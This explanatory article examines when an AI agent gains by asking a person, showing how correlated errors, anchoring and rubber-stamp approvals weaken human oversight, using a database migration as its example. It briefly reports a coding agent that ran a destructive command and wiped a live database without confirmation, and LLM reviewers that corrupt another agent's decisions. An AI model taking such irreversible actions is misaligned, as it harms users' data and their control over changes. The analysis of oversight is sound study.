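# How shared errors between an AI agent and a person limit the value of asking

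## What happens when an agent asks a person

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that produces text and also takes actions such as editing files, running programs, sending messages and placing orders. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents in roughly this way, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) emphasizes the tools that make the actions possible. Many agents can also pause during a task to ask a person a question, which developers build in because the person may know better. But the person can correct the agent only in cases where the person is right and the agent is wrong, and their separate accuracy rates don't show how many such cases there are. For example, a person who judges 90% of cases correctly can't correct any of the agent's mistakes if they all fall in the other 10%.

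Suppose a coding agent looks after the database of a small online shop. It has cleaned up the code that handles customer records and is about to run a migration, a file of commands that change the structure of a database. This migration deletes a table called old_addresses. The agent has concluded from the code that nothing uses the table any more. Deleting it tidies the database if the agent is right, but if the agent is wrong, part of the business stops working and the data survive only in a backup. The agent can message an engineer on the team before it runs the migration.

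The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, that reset the live database of a developer's personal project in July 2026 while repairing its structure. The agent ran a planning command and gave it the address of the live database instead of that of a disposable copy. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writing for Prisma, the company behind the database tool, explains that the tool wipes the disposable copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. This deleted all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, adds that the tool then began to rebuild the structure from an outdated folder of migrations, so two tables missing from the folder disappeared entirely. The developer had not required confirmation,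 so nobody had the chance to object. If asked, an engineer who recognised the address would have stopped the command, but one who saw only a routine planning step might well have approved it.

### What a question costs

Instead of asking right away, the agent could look for a log of which programs read old_addresses, or continue with other parts of the clean-up. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this choice between searching, asking and continuing. In their model, a question interrupts the person when it arrives, takes some of their time to answer, and causes a delay that lasts as long as the task stays unfinished. The delay matters less if the agent has other work to do in the meantime, and more if the person is looking after several agents, since each question then holds up the others.

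Recovering from an interruption can easily take a programmer longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research that puts recovery from an on-screen interruption at 10 to 15 minutes for someone fixing a bug and 30 to 60 minutes for someone working on architecture or security. Interrupting the engineer for a one-word reply about old_addresses could therefore take up a good part of the afternoon. Supervision is also tiring. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of the 203 developers said that coding agents left them with less work, but also found five or more of the tasks involved in supervising the agents very or extremely demanding.

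The value of asking is the expected improvement in the outcome from consulting the person, minus these costs. A query policy is a rule for when the agent asks and when it acts alone. To set such a rule well, a designer needs some idea of how good the answers will be, and published models make different assumptions about this. Wang and colleagues take the person's answers to be correct, which lets them isolate the problems of timing and capacity. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for wrong answers. After a failure, a robot either acts on its own diagnosis or asks a person one question and then acts, and the reply may mislead it. The paper's calculation assumes that the chance of a misleading reply is the same whether or not the robot's own diagnosis was right, which may not hold for the engineer and the database.

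### Three uses of an answer

The engineer's reply can enter the agent's decision in different ways, and a mistaken reply does different damage in each.

The person's answer may replace the agent's choice. The agent asks what should happen to old_addresses and does whatever the engineer decides. Researchers on "learning to defer", in which a model learns which cases to hand to a human expert, mostly study this arrangement; as *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes, either the model or the person makes the final decision. When the engineer decides, the agent takes on the engineer's mistakes as well as their knowledge. An agent that asked about every migration and always obeyed would be as accurate as the engineer, however much their errors overlapped. Overlap matters once the agent asks selectively, because the gain then depends on finding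 the cases where the engineer does better than the agent.

In a veto, the agent presents a finished proposal, such as "delete old_addresses", and the engineer approves or rejects it. Feng and colleagues call this person an approver, as opposed to a consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent is still shaping its plan. Madden gives the example of Prisma, which since version 6.15 has blocked its most destructive commands for any agent it detects until a human consents. (Madden thinks this is too weak and argues that tools should remove the dangerous commands altogether.) Two rates describe how well a veto works. The catch rate is the probability that the person rejects or corrects the proposal, given that it is wrong. The false-rejection rate is the probability that the person rejects it, given that it is right. If the person rejects a wrong proposal without correcting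 it, the agent still has to find the right action.

The agent can also combine the reply with its own estimate. Suppose it has searched the code and thinks the table is probably unused. If the engineer agrees, the agent becomes more confident and proceeds. If the engineer vaguely remembers the warehouse using the table, the agent becomes less confident and looks further. *DeCoDe* (He and Zou, 2025) presents a system that chooses case by case between deciding alone, deferring to a person and combining the two judgements. Combining them can occasionally produce an answer that neither party had. For example, the agent may have found that a label-printing program reads an archive, and the engineer may remember that the archive copies old_addresses every night. It takes both facts to show that the table is in use. But how much more confident the agent should become when the engineer agrees depends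 on whether the engineer's reply is based on anything the agent has not already seen.

### Four possible outcomes

For any one migration, the agent's judgement is right or wrong, and so is the engineer's. That gives four cells.

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** | **Both right:** the table is unused and both would delete it. | **Risk:** the table is unused, but the engineer wants to keep it. |
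| **Agent wrong** | **Opportunity:** the table is in use, and only the engineer realises it. | **Joint error:** the table is in use, and both would delete it. |

The names "opportunity" and "risk" come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which defines each as a share of all cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses the same table with plainer labels, such as "Human Right/AI Wrong". When both are right, asking takes the engineer's time and changes nothing. Shi and colleagues also imagine an oracle router, which picks the right answer whenever the person or the AI has it. It fails only when both are wrong, so no policy that chooses between the two answers can do better.

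Suppose an agent preparing a database migration has searched the shop's code and found no mention of the table old_addresses. The engineer remembers that the warehouse prints its shipping labels with a separate program, which the agent cannot access, and that this program reads the table every night. By asking the engineer before the migration, the agent prevents a morning without shipments. The engineer doesn't need to be a better judge of databases in general, but only to have seen something the agent has not.

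In a variant of this case, the team's internal wiki has a two-year-old page that lists old_addresses as retired. A colleague later connected the label program to the table and forgot to update the page. The agent reads the page and concludes that the table can be deleted. The engineer, who never worked with the warehouse, checks the same page and replies that deletion is fine. Both have been reasonably careful, but the labels still fail to print. A more senior engineer who relied on the page would have made the same mistake.

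If the agent combines the reply with its own estimate, the outcome can be worse than if it had never asked. It now has two judgments in favor of deletion, both based on the same outdated page, and may skip a check of the logs that it would otherwise have made. Treating the two judgments as independent confirmation is correlation neglect. The information overlap (the share of one party's evidence that the other party already has) was almost complete before the engineer replied.

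Amazon has described an incident with a similar source. It says that one of several outages on its shopping site in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In this case the engineer consulted the AI, the reverse of the database case. Amazon attributes the outage to user error. AI's role in the other outages is disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a *Financial Times* report that AI-assisted changes were first listed in an internal document as a factor in a run of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools. Even by Amazon's account, the error from the outdated wiki passed through a person and still affected the live system.

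Across many cases, the table also shows how much the two sets of errors overlap. Suppose the agent and the engineer separately judge 100 migrations and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the engineer will also be wrong on about a fifth of the 20 migrations the agent gets wrong, which makes about 4 joint errors and leaves about 16 opportunities. If they get the same 20 wrong, there are no opportunities, even though each is still right 80 times out of 100. The error correlation, often written as the Greek letter phi, distinguishes these situations by measuring the correlation between two yes/no facts about each case, "the agent is wrong" and "the person is wrong". At zero, the errors are independent. Above zero, the engineer is wrong more often when the agent is wrong than when it is right, and below zero, less often. If both accuracies stay fixed, a higher correlation makes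 asking less valuable because each additional joint error removes an opportunity.

### Blind spots and anchoring

The stale wiki page produced a shared blind spot, which is a kind of case that both the agent and the person get wrong even when neither sees the other's answer. The engineer would have given the same answer about old_addresses if someone had asked a week earlier, with no agent involved.

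The conversation itself can also cause joint errors. For example, the agent might write to the engineer who knows about the warehouse's label program: "old_addresses is unused. No code refers to it and the wiki lists it as retired. Approve deletion?" The engineer finds nothing wrong with either reason and approves. They don't think of the label program, because the message drew their attention to the code and the wiki. If the agent had asked "Which programs read old_addresses?", the engineer would have named the label program at once. Anchoring, the pull of a proposal already seen on a person's own judgement, turns an opportunity to correct the agent's error into a joint error.

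The two failures look identical in the shop's records. In both, the agent proposed a bad deletion, an engineer approved it, and the labels did not print. They differ in the answer the engineer would have given without seeing the proposal, and the only way to find that out is to have people judge some cases unaided. Shi and colleagues do this when they calculate opportunity and risk separately for people who work alone and people who work with AI assistance. Measuring people's answers only after they have seen the proposal mixes the two causes.

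The two causes also need different remedies. To reduce anchoring, the agent can ask an open question before showing its proposal, but the engineer with the stale wiki page would give the same wrong answer in either order. Correcting a shared blind spot requires evidence that neither of them has used, such as a log of the programs that read the table, or a colleague from the warehouse. Both causes can also affect the same answer. If the agent's message links to the wiki page, an engineer who only faintly remembers the label program sees both the agent's conclusion and the bad evidence for it.

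Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever arrives. This differs slightly from anchoring, because an engineer who clicks "approve" without reading has formed no judgement for the proposal to influence, but it still lowers the catch rate.

### When the person is the authority

Many of the questions agents ask can't be answered wrongly in the sense the table requires. Wang and colleagues imagine two coding agents waiting for the same person. One has to report each day's sales and needs to know which time zone defines the day. The other is working on a checkout page and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the person decides such things, the answer is right because the person gave it, so Wang and colleagues' assumption of correct answers suits these cases well.

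Agents often stop to ask people questions. In Anthropic's analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which was the most common reason. Another 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. A choice between approaches may be a matter of taste, or it may have a right answer that the user can miss, and the analysis counts both in the same category.

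The migration can raise both sorts of question at once. The shop's owner decides whether to keep the old addresses of former customers, but whether any program still reads the table is a question of fact, and the owner can be as wrong about it as the agent. An owner who says "delete them, we don't need them" may be stating a wish or repeating a claim from the wiki page. An agent that treats the reply only as a wish will act on any factual mistake in it.

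The table therefore doesn't cover questions of pure preference, and the error correlation has no meaning for them. For questions of fact and judgement, the evidence must show how often people are right on the cases that agents get wrong, both when they answer alone and after they have seen the agent's proposal. It must also show whether a query policy can find those cases often enough to make asking worthwhile.

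## How shared errors change the value of one question

Three numbers determine how often an agent and a person land in each of the four cells: the agent's accuracy (*a*, the share of cases it gets right), the person's accuracy (*h*), and the correlation between their errors (phi, φ). The agent is wrong on 1 − *a* of the cases and the person on 1 − *h*.

### Filling in the table

If the errors are independent, joint error is simply (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). With a positive correlation, joint error is larger than this product, and Shi and colleagues call the difference "excess joint error". Phi puts the same difference on a standard scale, by dividing it by the standard deviations of the two error variables. A yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives

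joint error = (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + φ × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *h*))

The same equation appears in the analysis of human-AI teams by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* The other cells follow by subtraction, because each of the agent's mistakes is either a joint error or an opportunity, and each of the person's mistakes is either a joint error or a risk:

opportunity = (1 − *a*) − joint error

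risk = (1 − *h*) − joint error

Suppose the agent judges 90% of migrations correctly and the engineer 80%. The product of their error rates is 2%, and the square root of the product of both error rates and both accuracy rates is 0.12. Each 0.1 increase in phi adds 1.2 joint errors per 100 migrations and removes 1.2 opportunities for the engineer to correct the agent.

| φ | Both right | Opportunity | Risk | Joint error |
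|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.67 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The middle row is realistic, since Shi and colleagues measured a phi of 0.41 between people and AI models. In that row, the team loses more than half of its opportunities, although neither party is any less accurate.

Training the engineer raises opportunity only a little. With independent errors, opportunity equals (1 − *a*)*h*, so the engineer's accuracy matters only in the tenth of cases that the agent gets wrong. Raising that accuracy from 80% to 90% would increase opportunity from 8 points to 9. If the engineer stayed at 80% but the errors had a phi of 0.4, opportunity would fall from 8 points to 3.2. The more accurate the agent, the larger this loss is relative to the gain from training.

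### Why a moderate phi can mean total overlap

In the last row phi has reached its maximum for this pair, which is 0.67 and not 1. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, explain why such limits exist: two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs at all. The agent makes ten mistakes per 100 migrations and the engineer can share all ten, but the engineer makes ten more on cases where the agent is right. A correlation of 1 would require the two sets of mistakes to be identical. A paper on investment risk, *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), derives the general formula for the limit. When the agent is at least as accurate as the person, it simplifies to

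maximum φ = √((1 − *a*)*h* / (*a*(1 − *h*)))

For an agent with 99% accuracy and the same engineer, the maximum phi is only 0.20. At that value the engineer misses every mistake the agent makes, even though most researchers would call a correlation of 0.2 weak. A published phi is therefore of little use for judging the value of asking unless both accuracies are reported with it.

Pohle and colleagues think phi is the wrong measure of dependence for this reason. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, as did 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones. Phi between vaccination and recovery is 0.23. Cole's coefficient, which for a positive dependence divides the excess by the largest excess possible, is 0.83. For the agent and the engineer, a phi of 0.4 corresponds to a Cole's coefficient of 0.6. This is also the share of opportunities lost to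 the overlap, which removes 4.8 of the 8 that independent errors would leave. Cole's coefficient always equals this share when the agent is at least as accurate as the person.

### Always taking the person's answer

The formulas show why an agent that always asks and obeys ends up exactly as accurate as the engineer. It gains all the opportunities and suffers all the risks, so the change in accuracy is

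opportunity − risk = ((1 − *a*) − joint error) − ((1 − *h*) − joint error) = *h* − *a*

The rate of joint error cancels in the subtraction, so the result doesn't depend on phi. The team loses ten points in each row of the table: 8 − 18, 3.2 − 13.2 and 0 − 10. The identity also holds in Shi and colleagues' data, where the human committees were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, and the AI was right and the committees wrong on 15.5%. The difference of −2.8 points equals the committees' accuracy (62.5%) minus the AI's (65.3%).

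Phi also has no effect on the team's accuracy if a coin toss settles each disagreement. Guo and colleagues show that this rule always produces the average of the two accuracies, here 85%, because it captures half of the opportunities and incurs half of the risks. To benefit from a low correlation, the team needs some indication of who is right in a given case.

### Taking it only when it helps

Suppose the final decision follows the person on a share *s* of the opportunity cases and a share *t* of the risk cases. Where both parties give the same answer, the decision keeps it. The team's accuracy then differs from the agent's by

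gain over the agent = *s* × opportunity − *t* × risk

An agent that always asks and obeys has *s* = *t* = 1. The oracle router has *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, so it gains the whole opportunity over the agent. Its gain over the better of the two parties is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, as Shi and colleagues note. Real selection falls between always obeying and the oracle router.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a condition for complementarity, a result better than either party achieves alone. When the final decision follows the person against the AI, it must be right more often than wrong. They call this human correction, and in the notation here it means that *s* × opportunity exceeds *t* × risk. Algorithmic correction is the same condition for decisions that follow the AI against the person. If the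 AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough by itself, because a team that beats the AI also beats the less accurate person.

The conditions were checked against seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. In the study of knee scans, there were plenty of cases where the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their correct reading in nine out of ten of them, or 202 times. But they were equally stubborn when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their mistaken reading 238 times. They lost more cases this way than they gained, and ended up at 77% accuracy, below the AI's 80%.

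In the four datasets where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, human correction did not improve on the AI's accuracy. Combining the two beat either alone only in the other three, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. These results show that human correction doesn't guarantee a gain, even when the AI makes mistakes that people could correct. But seven datasets, several with a simulated AI, can't establish that people never improve on a more accurate AI.

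### An independent 70% or a dependent 90%

A team could reasonably hesitate between two engineers. One is right only 70% of the time, but makes errors independent of the agent's. The other is right 90% of the time, as often as the agent, but makes errors that correlate with the agent's, with a phi of 0.4.

| | Opportunity | Risk | Always obeyed | Oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70% accurate, φ = 0** | 7 | 27 | 70% | 97% |
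| **90% accurate, φ = 0.4** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 90% | 95.4% |

The less accurate engineer can correct more of the agent's mistakes, but the system has to tell those 7 cases apart from the 27 in which the engineer is wrong and the agent is right. If the system accepts a share *s* of the useful corrections and a share *t* of the harmful ones from either engineer, the 70% engineer yields the larger gain only when 7*s* − 27*t* is greater than 5.4*s* − 5.4*t*, which means *s* must be more than 13.5 times *t*. When the system accepts 80% of the useful corrections and 5% of the harmful ones, the 70% engineer yields slightly more, 4.25 points against 4.05. If it accepts 10% of the harmful ones instead, the 90% engineer yields more, 3.8 points against 2.9.

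People who choose for themselves whether to follow an AI fall far short of this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it 34% of the time, so *t* is 0.66. When mistaken advice contradicted a correct judgement, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so *s* is 0.80. At these rates, the 70% engineer would reach about 78% accuracy after seeing the agent's answer, far below the agent's accuracy alone. The 90% engineer would reach 90.8%.

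An engineer whose errors are more independent of the agent's is therefore more useful than a more accurate engineer only if the system can tell when to use the answer. The more accurate engineer offers fewer opportunities only when their errors overlap considerably with the agent's. In this example, the 90% engineer would offer more opportunities than the 70% engineer at any phi below 0.22.

Guo and colleagues argue that choosing between the two parties' answers gets harder as their errors become more correlated. In their model, each party reports an answer and a confidence level. When the correlation is high, the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both parties are close to guessing, so their confidence levels are of little help in determining who is right. They conclude that above a threshold correlation, no rule based on answers and confidence can be more accurate than the better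 party alone. The mechanism is plausible, but their simple formula for the threshold holds only when both accuracies are near 50%. For a 90% accurate agent and an 80% accurate engineer, it gives a threshold of 3.1, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### When a question is worth its cost

A query policy has to decide before hearing the answer. Assume that the agent will do what the person decides, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that the stake is the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. The agent should then ask when

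stake × (person's accuracy on the asked cases − agent's accuracy on the asked cases) > cost of asking

The overall accuracies don't appear in this rule, so it can pay to ask an engineer who is less accurate than the agent overall.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a special case of the rule, in which a person delegates a yes/no task to an agent and the right answer is by definition what the person wants. The person's accuracy is therefore 100%, and the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If a question costs $10 and a wrong migration costs $1,000, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. This threshold is sound for questions of preference, but for questions of fact the 1 must be replaced with the engineer's accuracy on such cases. If that accuracy is 80%, the threshold drops to 79%,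 and an agent that is 90% sure should go ahead without asking.

Experiments can also build in the assumption that the agent and the person share no errors. Wang and colleagues tested their query policies on agents that had to pick, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver by an unstated deadline. A scripted stand-in for the person gave the true deadline whenever it answered, so it never shared an error with the agent.

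A fairly small overlap in errors can ruin a policy of asking only about uncertain cases if the shared errors fall on those cases. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 migrations and marks 200 as uncertain. It is right on 120 of those 200 and on 780 of the other 800, so its overall accuracy is again 90%. If the engineer is right on 80% of both groups, asking about the uncertain ones yields 160 correct decisions instead of 120, which prevents 40 mistakes with 200 questions. If a mistake costs $1,000, each question saves $200 on average, before subtracting the $10 it costs to ask.

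Now suppose that the engineer finds the same 200 migrations difficult, and gets 120 of them right and 680 of the other 800. The engineer's overall accuracy is still 80%. If the engineer's and the agent's errors are unrelated within each group, they share 35 mistakes instead of 20. Phi is then only 0.125, and opportunity falls from 8 points to 6.5. But the policy now gains nothing for the $2,000 spent on the 200 questions, because the engineer is no better than the agent on those cases. A designer who knew both overall accuracies and phi would miss this problem, because only the engineer's accuracy on the uncertain cases reveals it.

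### Approving and rejecting

A veto calls for a slightly different calculation, because letting a bad action through usually costs more than blocking a good one. Requesting approval pays when

(1 − *a*) × catch rate × loss avoided > *a* × false-rejection rate × loss from blocking + cost of asking

Here *a* is the agent's accuracy on the proposals it submits. If the proposal does not influence the engineer's judgement, both rates can be calculated from the table of four cells. The catch rate is opportunity divided by the agent's error rate, and the false-rejection rate is risk divided by *a*. For the engineer with 80% accuracy, a phi of 0 gives a catch rate of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 20%. At a phi of 0.4, the catch rate falls to 32%, while the false-rejection rate improves only to 15%.

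Assume that a bad deletion costs $1,000, blocking a good one costs $200 and the engineer's time costs $10 per request. If the errors are independent, each request for approval saves an expected $80 by blocking bad deletions and loses $36 by blocking good ones, so it is worth $80 − $36 − $10 = $34. Asking is worthwhile even though the engineer is less accurate than the agent and would do more harm than good if both kinds of mistake cost the same. At a phi of 0.4, each request loses about $4 ($32 − $26.40 − $10). Asking breaks even at a phi of 0.35. An anchored engineer may do worse than these figures suggest.

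An engineer who approves everything has a catch rate and a false-rejection rate of zero. Every proposal goes ahead as it would have without review, so each request wastes $10. Yet 90% of this engineer's decisions are right, because 90% of the agent's proposals are. A manager who compared engineers by accuracy would rank this one above the independent engineer, who is right 80% of the time. When accuracy is measured over approved and rejected proposals, an engineer can score well by agreeing with an accurate agent without evaluating its proposals.

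The catch rate alone is no better a measure, since someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The two rates also tend to move together. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) examines this using language models that review and can overrule another agent, sometimes correcting its decision and sometimes corrupting it. Giving the reviewers an explicit menu of actions eliminated the harmful overrulings for one of two models, but that model then also declined useful interventions.

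As agents improve, the veto becomes harder to justify. There are nine good proposals for every bad one at 90% accuracy, and ninety-nine at 99%. With the losses above and a free review, the catch rate must be at least 1.8 times the false-rejection rate at 90% accuracy, and nearly 20 times at 99%. The independent 80% engineer has a ratio of 4, which is enough at 90% accuracy but not at 99%. A larger loss from bad actions lowers the required ratio, which is a reason to reserve approvals for actions that are hard to undo.

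### What agreement proves

An agent that asks for a second opinion usually hopes to hear that it was right. On a yes/no question, the agent and the engineer agree when both are right and when both are wrong. The chance that the agent is right, given that they agree, is therefore

both right / (both right + joint error)

Before the engineer replies, the chance is 90%.

| φ | How often they agree | Agent right if they agree | Agent right if they disagree |
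|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 97.3% | 69.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.6% | 91.9% | 80.5% |
| 0.67 | 90% | 88.9% | 100% |

When an agent and a person make errors independently, their agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2.7%. If their errors are correlated with a phi of 0.4, agreement cuts it only to 8.1%. An agent that ignored this correlation (correlation neglect) would expect the 2.7% rate but make three times as many mistakes.

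In the last row, agreement makes the agent less likely to be right. At the maximum correlation, the engineer shares all ten of the agent's mistakes, so the two disagree only on ten migrations that the agent got right. They agree on the other 90, where the agent is right on 80 and wrong on ten. Agreement is evidence that the agent is right only if the engineer is more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. For this pair, that stops being true at a phi of about 0.56.

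The second column can mislead anyone who monitors such a system. As the correlation rises, the agent and the engineer agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the agent is right. A team that treated frequent agreement as a sign of good supervision would therefore rate supervision highest when the engineer caught none of the agent's errors.

Disagreement is more useful, though it doesn't show that the engineer is right. Even with independent errors, the agent is right in 69% of the disputes. If it has nothing else to go on, it should keep its answer, and it has gained nothing by asking. But a disagreement can direct further checking to the right cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure of this kind, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. To improve on the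 agent alone, the second person has to be right more often than the agent is in those disputes. With independent errors, someone who is right in 80% of them does better than the agent's 69.2% and brings the team's accuracy to 92.8%. At a phi of 0.4, the agent is right in 80.5% of disputes, and the team's accuracy with the same second person falls to 89.9%, slightly below the agent alone. At the maximum phi, it is only 88%.

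This still treats the second person's errors as independent of everyone else's. In the six datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people's decisions usually correlated more with other people's than with the machine's. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, but it never beat the machine alone.

### When the answer is not yes or no

All of this assumes that when the agent and the person are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the two can also give different wrong answers. (Numerical estimates, which can be slightly or badly wrong, need a different kind of model.) Say the agent has to name the program that reads old_addresses before it can move the table. It names the invoicing program and the engineer names the customer newsletter, but the label program is actually the one that reads it.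 An oracle router fails here because neither answer is right. But an agent that notices the conflict has a reason to look at the access log before it changes anything.

Phi doesn't measure this difference, since it depends only on whether each party is wrong. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.4, so that the agent and the engineer are both wrong on 6.8 cases in 100. If they give different wrong answers in half of those cases, only 3.4 false agreements remain among about 80 agreements, and the chance that an agreed answer is right rises from 91.9% to 95.8%. The benefit depends on why each of them is wrong. Two people guessing will often name different programs, but if both have read the wiki page and it names the invoicing program, they will give the same wrong answer whether the question is open-ended or yes/no.

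## How much a dependent source of information can add

Some questions, of which there are many, have numerical answers. Before the migration, for example, the agent may need to tell the shop's owner how many minutes the site will be offline. If the true figure is 45, estimates of 40 and 200 are both wrong, but 40 is close enough, so counting right and wrong answers no longer works. Statisticians instead use the variance of the errors, which is their average squared size when the estimates are right on average. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. Two sources are dependent if they tend to miss in the same direction, which is measured by the correlation coefficient between their errors, ρ (rho). Unlike phi, rho reflects how far and in which direction each estimate missed.

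### A ceiling on correlated sources

Suppose the agent can ask several engineers who are all equally precise, and the errors of any two of them have the correlation ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as precise as *k* dependent ones:

equivalent number of independent sources = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

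Each engineer's error has a part that everyone shares, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a private part. Averaging *k* estimates divides the variance of the private part by *k* but doesn't change the shared part. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 minutes and ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average stays above about 7 minutes no matter how many engineers are asked.

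| Sources | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, asking any number of them gives no more information than asking two whose errors are independent. For a correlation of ρ, the limit is 1/ρ independent engineers. The agent's own estimate also counts as a source. If it is as precise as the engineers' estimates and equally correlated with them, asking one engineer raises the total from 1 to the equivalent of 1.33 independent sources, and asking a second raises it only to 1.5. The second question adds half as much information as the first but interrupts someone for just as long.

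The same limit applies to some models of probability judgements. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), many independent experts together provide near-perfect information, but if every pair of experts has correlation ρ, their combined evidence never exceeds 1/ρ times the evidence of one expert.

Experts' judgements often correlate strongly. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites average correlations of 0.60 among magazine staff forecasting advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. With a correlation of 0.8, Clemen and Winkler's formula would make even a large crowd of experts worth only about 1.25 independent ones. But the formula needs the correlation between the experts' errors, and judgements can correlate strongly even when the errors are unrelated, because good forecasters are all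 close to the truth. Suppose the variance of the true values is four times that of the errors. Two forecasters with independent errors would then produce judgements that correlate at 0.8, yet asking the second one would double the precision. Applying the formula therefore requires measuring the errors, which can only be done when the true answers are known.

### When the person is less precise than the agent

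With equally precise sources, a higher correlation always makes the second source less valuable. This is no longer true when one source is more precise than the other. Suppose the agent's estimates of the outage have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the engineer's have one of 20. The best weighted average gives the engineer a weight of

(σ<sub>A</sub>² − ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>E</sub>) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>E</sub>)

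where σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>E</sub> are the two standard deviations, and the agent gets the rest. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, explains this formula for physicists who combine results from different experiments.

| ρ | Weight on the engineer | Standard deviation of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.9 minutes |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 9.7 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10 minutes |
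| 0.8 | −33% | 8.9 minutes |
| 0.9 | −57% | 7.4 minutes |

The engineer's weight reaches zero, and the agent gains nothing by asking, when the correlation equals σ<sub>A</sub>/σ<sub>E</sub>, which is 0.5 for this pair. At higher correlations, the weight is negative and the engineer's answer becomes useful again. At a correlation of 0.8, it improves the agent's estimate exactly as much as an independent answer would.

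A negative weight on the engineer's estimate makes sense if the engineer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, but larger. Suppose the agent estimates 60 minutes and the engineer 75. At a correlation of 0.8, both estimates are probably too high, the engineer's more so, and the best estimate is 55 minutes, below both. The gap between the two estimates indicates the size of their shared error. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives the same explanation for negative weights on economic forecasts.

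An agent could rarely exploit this, because it would have to know the correlation quite accurately. If it assumed 0.8 and subtracted a third of the gap, but the true correlation was 0.4, its combined estimate would have a standard deviation of 12.3 minutes, worse than the 10 minutes it had without asking. Radchenko and colleagues find that weights estimated from data are especially unstable in this region, and that setting negative weights to zero improves the combined forecast. Lista also warns, based on the formula, that assuming a correlation of 1 isn't always cautious, since it can make the combined result look more precise than it is.

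Shared evidence alone can't make the engineer's weight negative. If each party simply averages its pieces of evidence, and the agent has more of them, the correlation is highest when the agent has everything the engineer has. The correlation then equals σ<sub>A</sub>/σ<sub>E</sub>, and the engineer's weight is zero. A negative weight requires something more, such as the engineer overreacting to a misleading test run that the agent also relies on.

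### Evidence the agent already has

A correlation doesn't show where the dependence comes from. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) derives the dependence from the evidence each party sees, continuing a line of work that includes *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987). In the 2026 model, each party sees some of a pool of equally informative cues about an unknown quantity and reports the average of the cues it sees.

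Amin and colleagues study a person who receives an AI's signal and then decides. The same algebra applies with the roles swapped, when an agent asks an engineer for a signal and then decides. In this case, the information overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the engineer's cues that the agent already has.

The engineer's answer then splits into two parts:

engineer's answer = λ × agent's estimate + (1 − λ) × new part

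The errors in the new part are independent of the agent's errors, so only the new part can improve the agent's estimate. Its precision is

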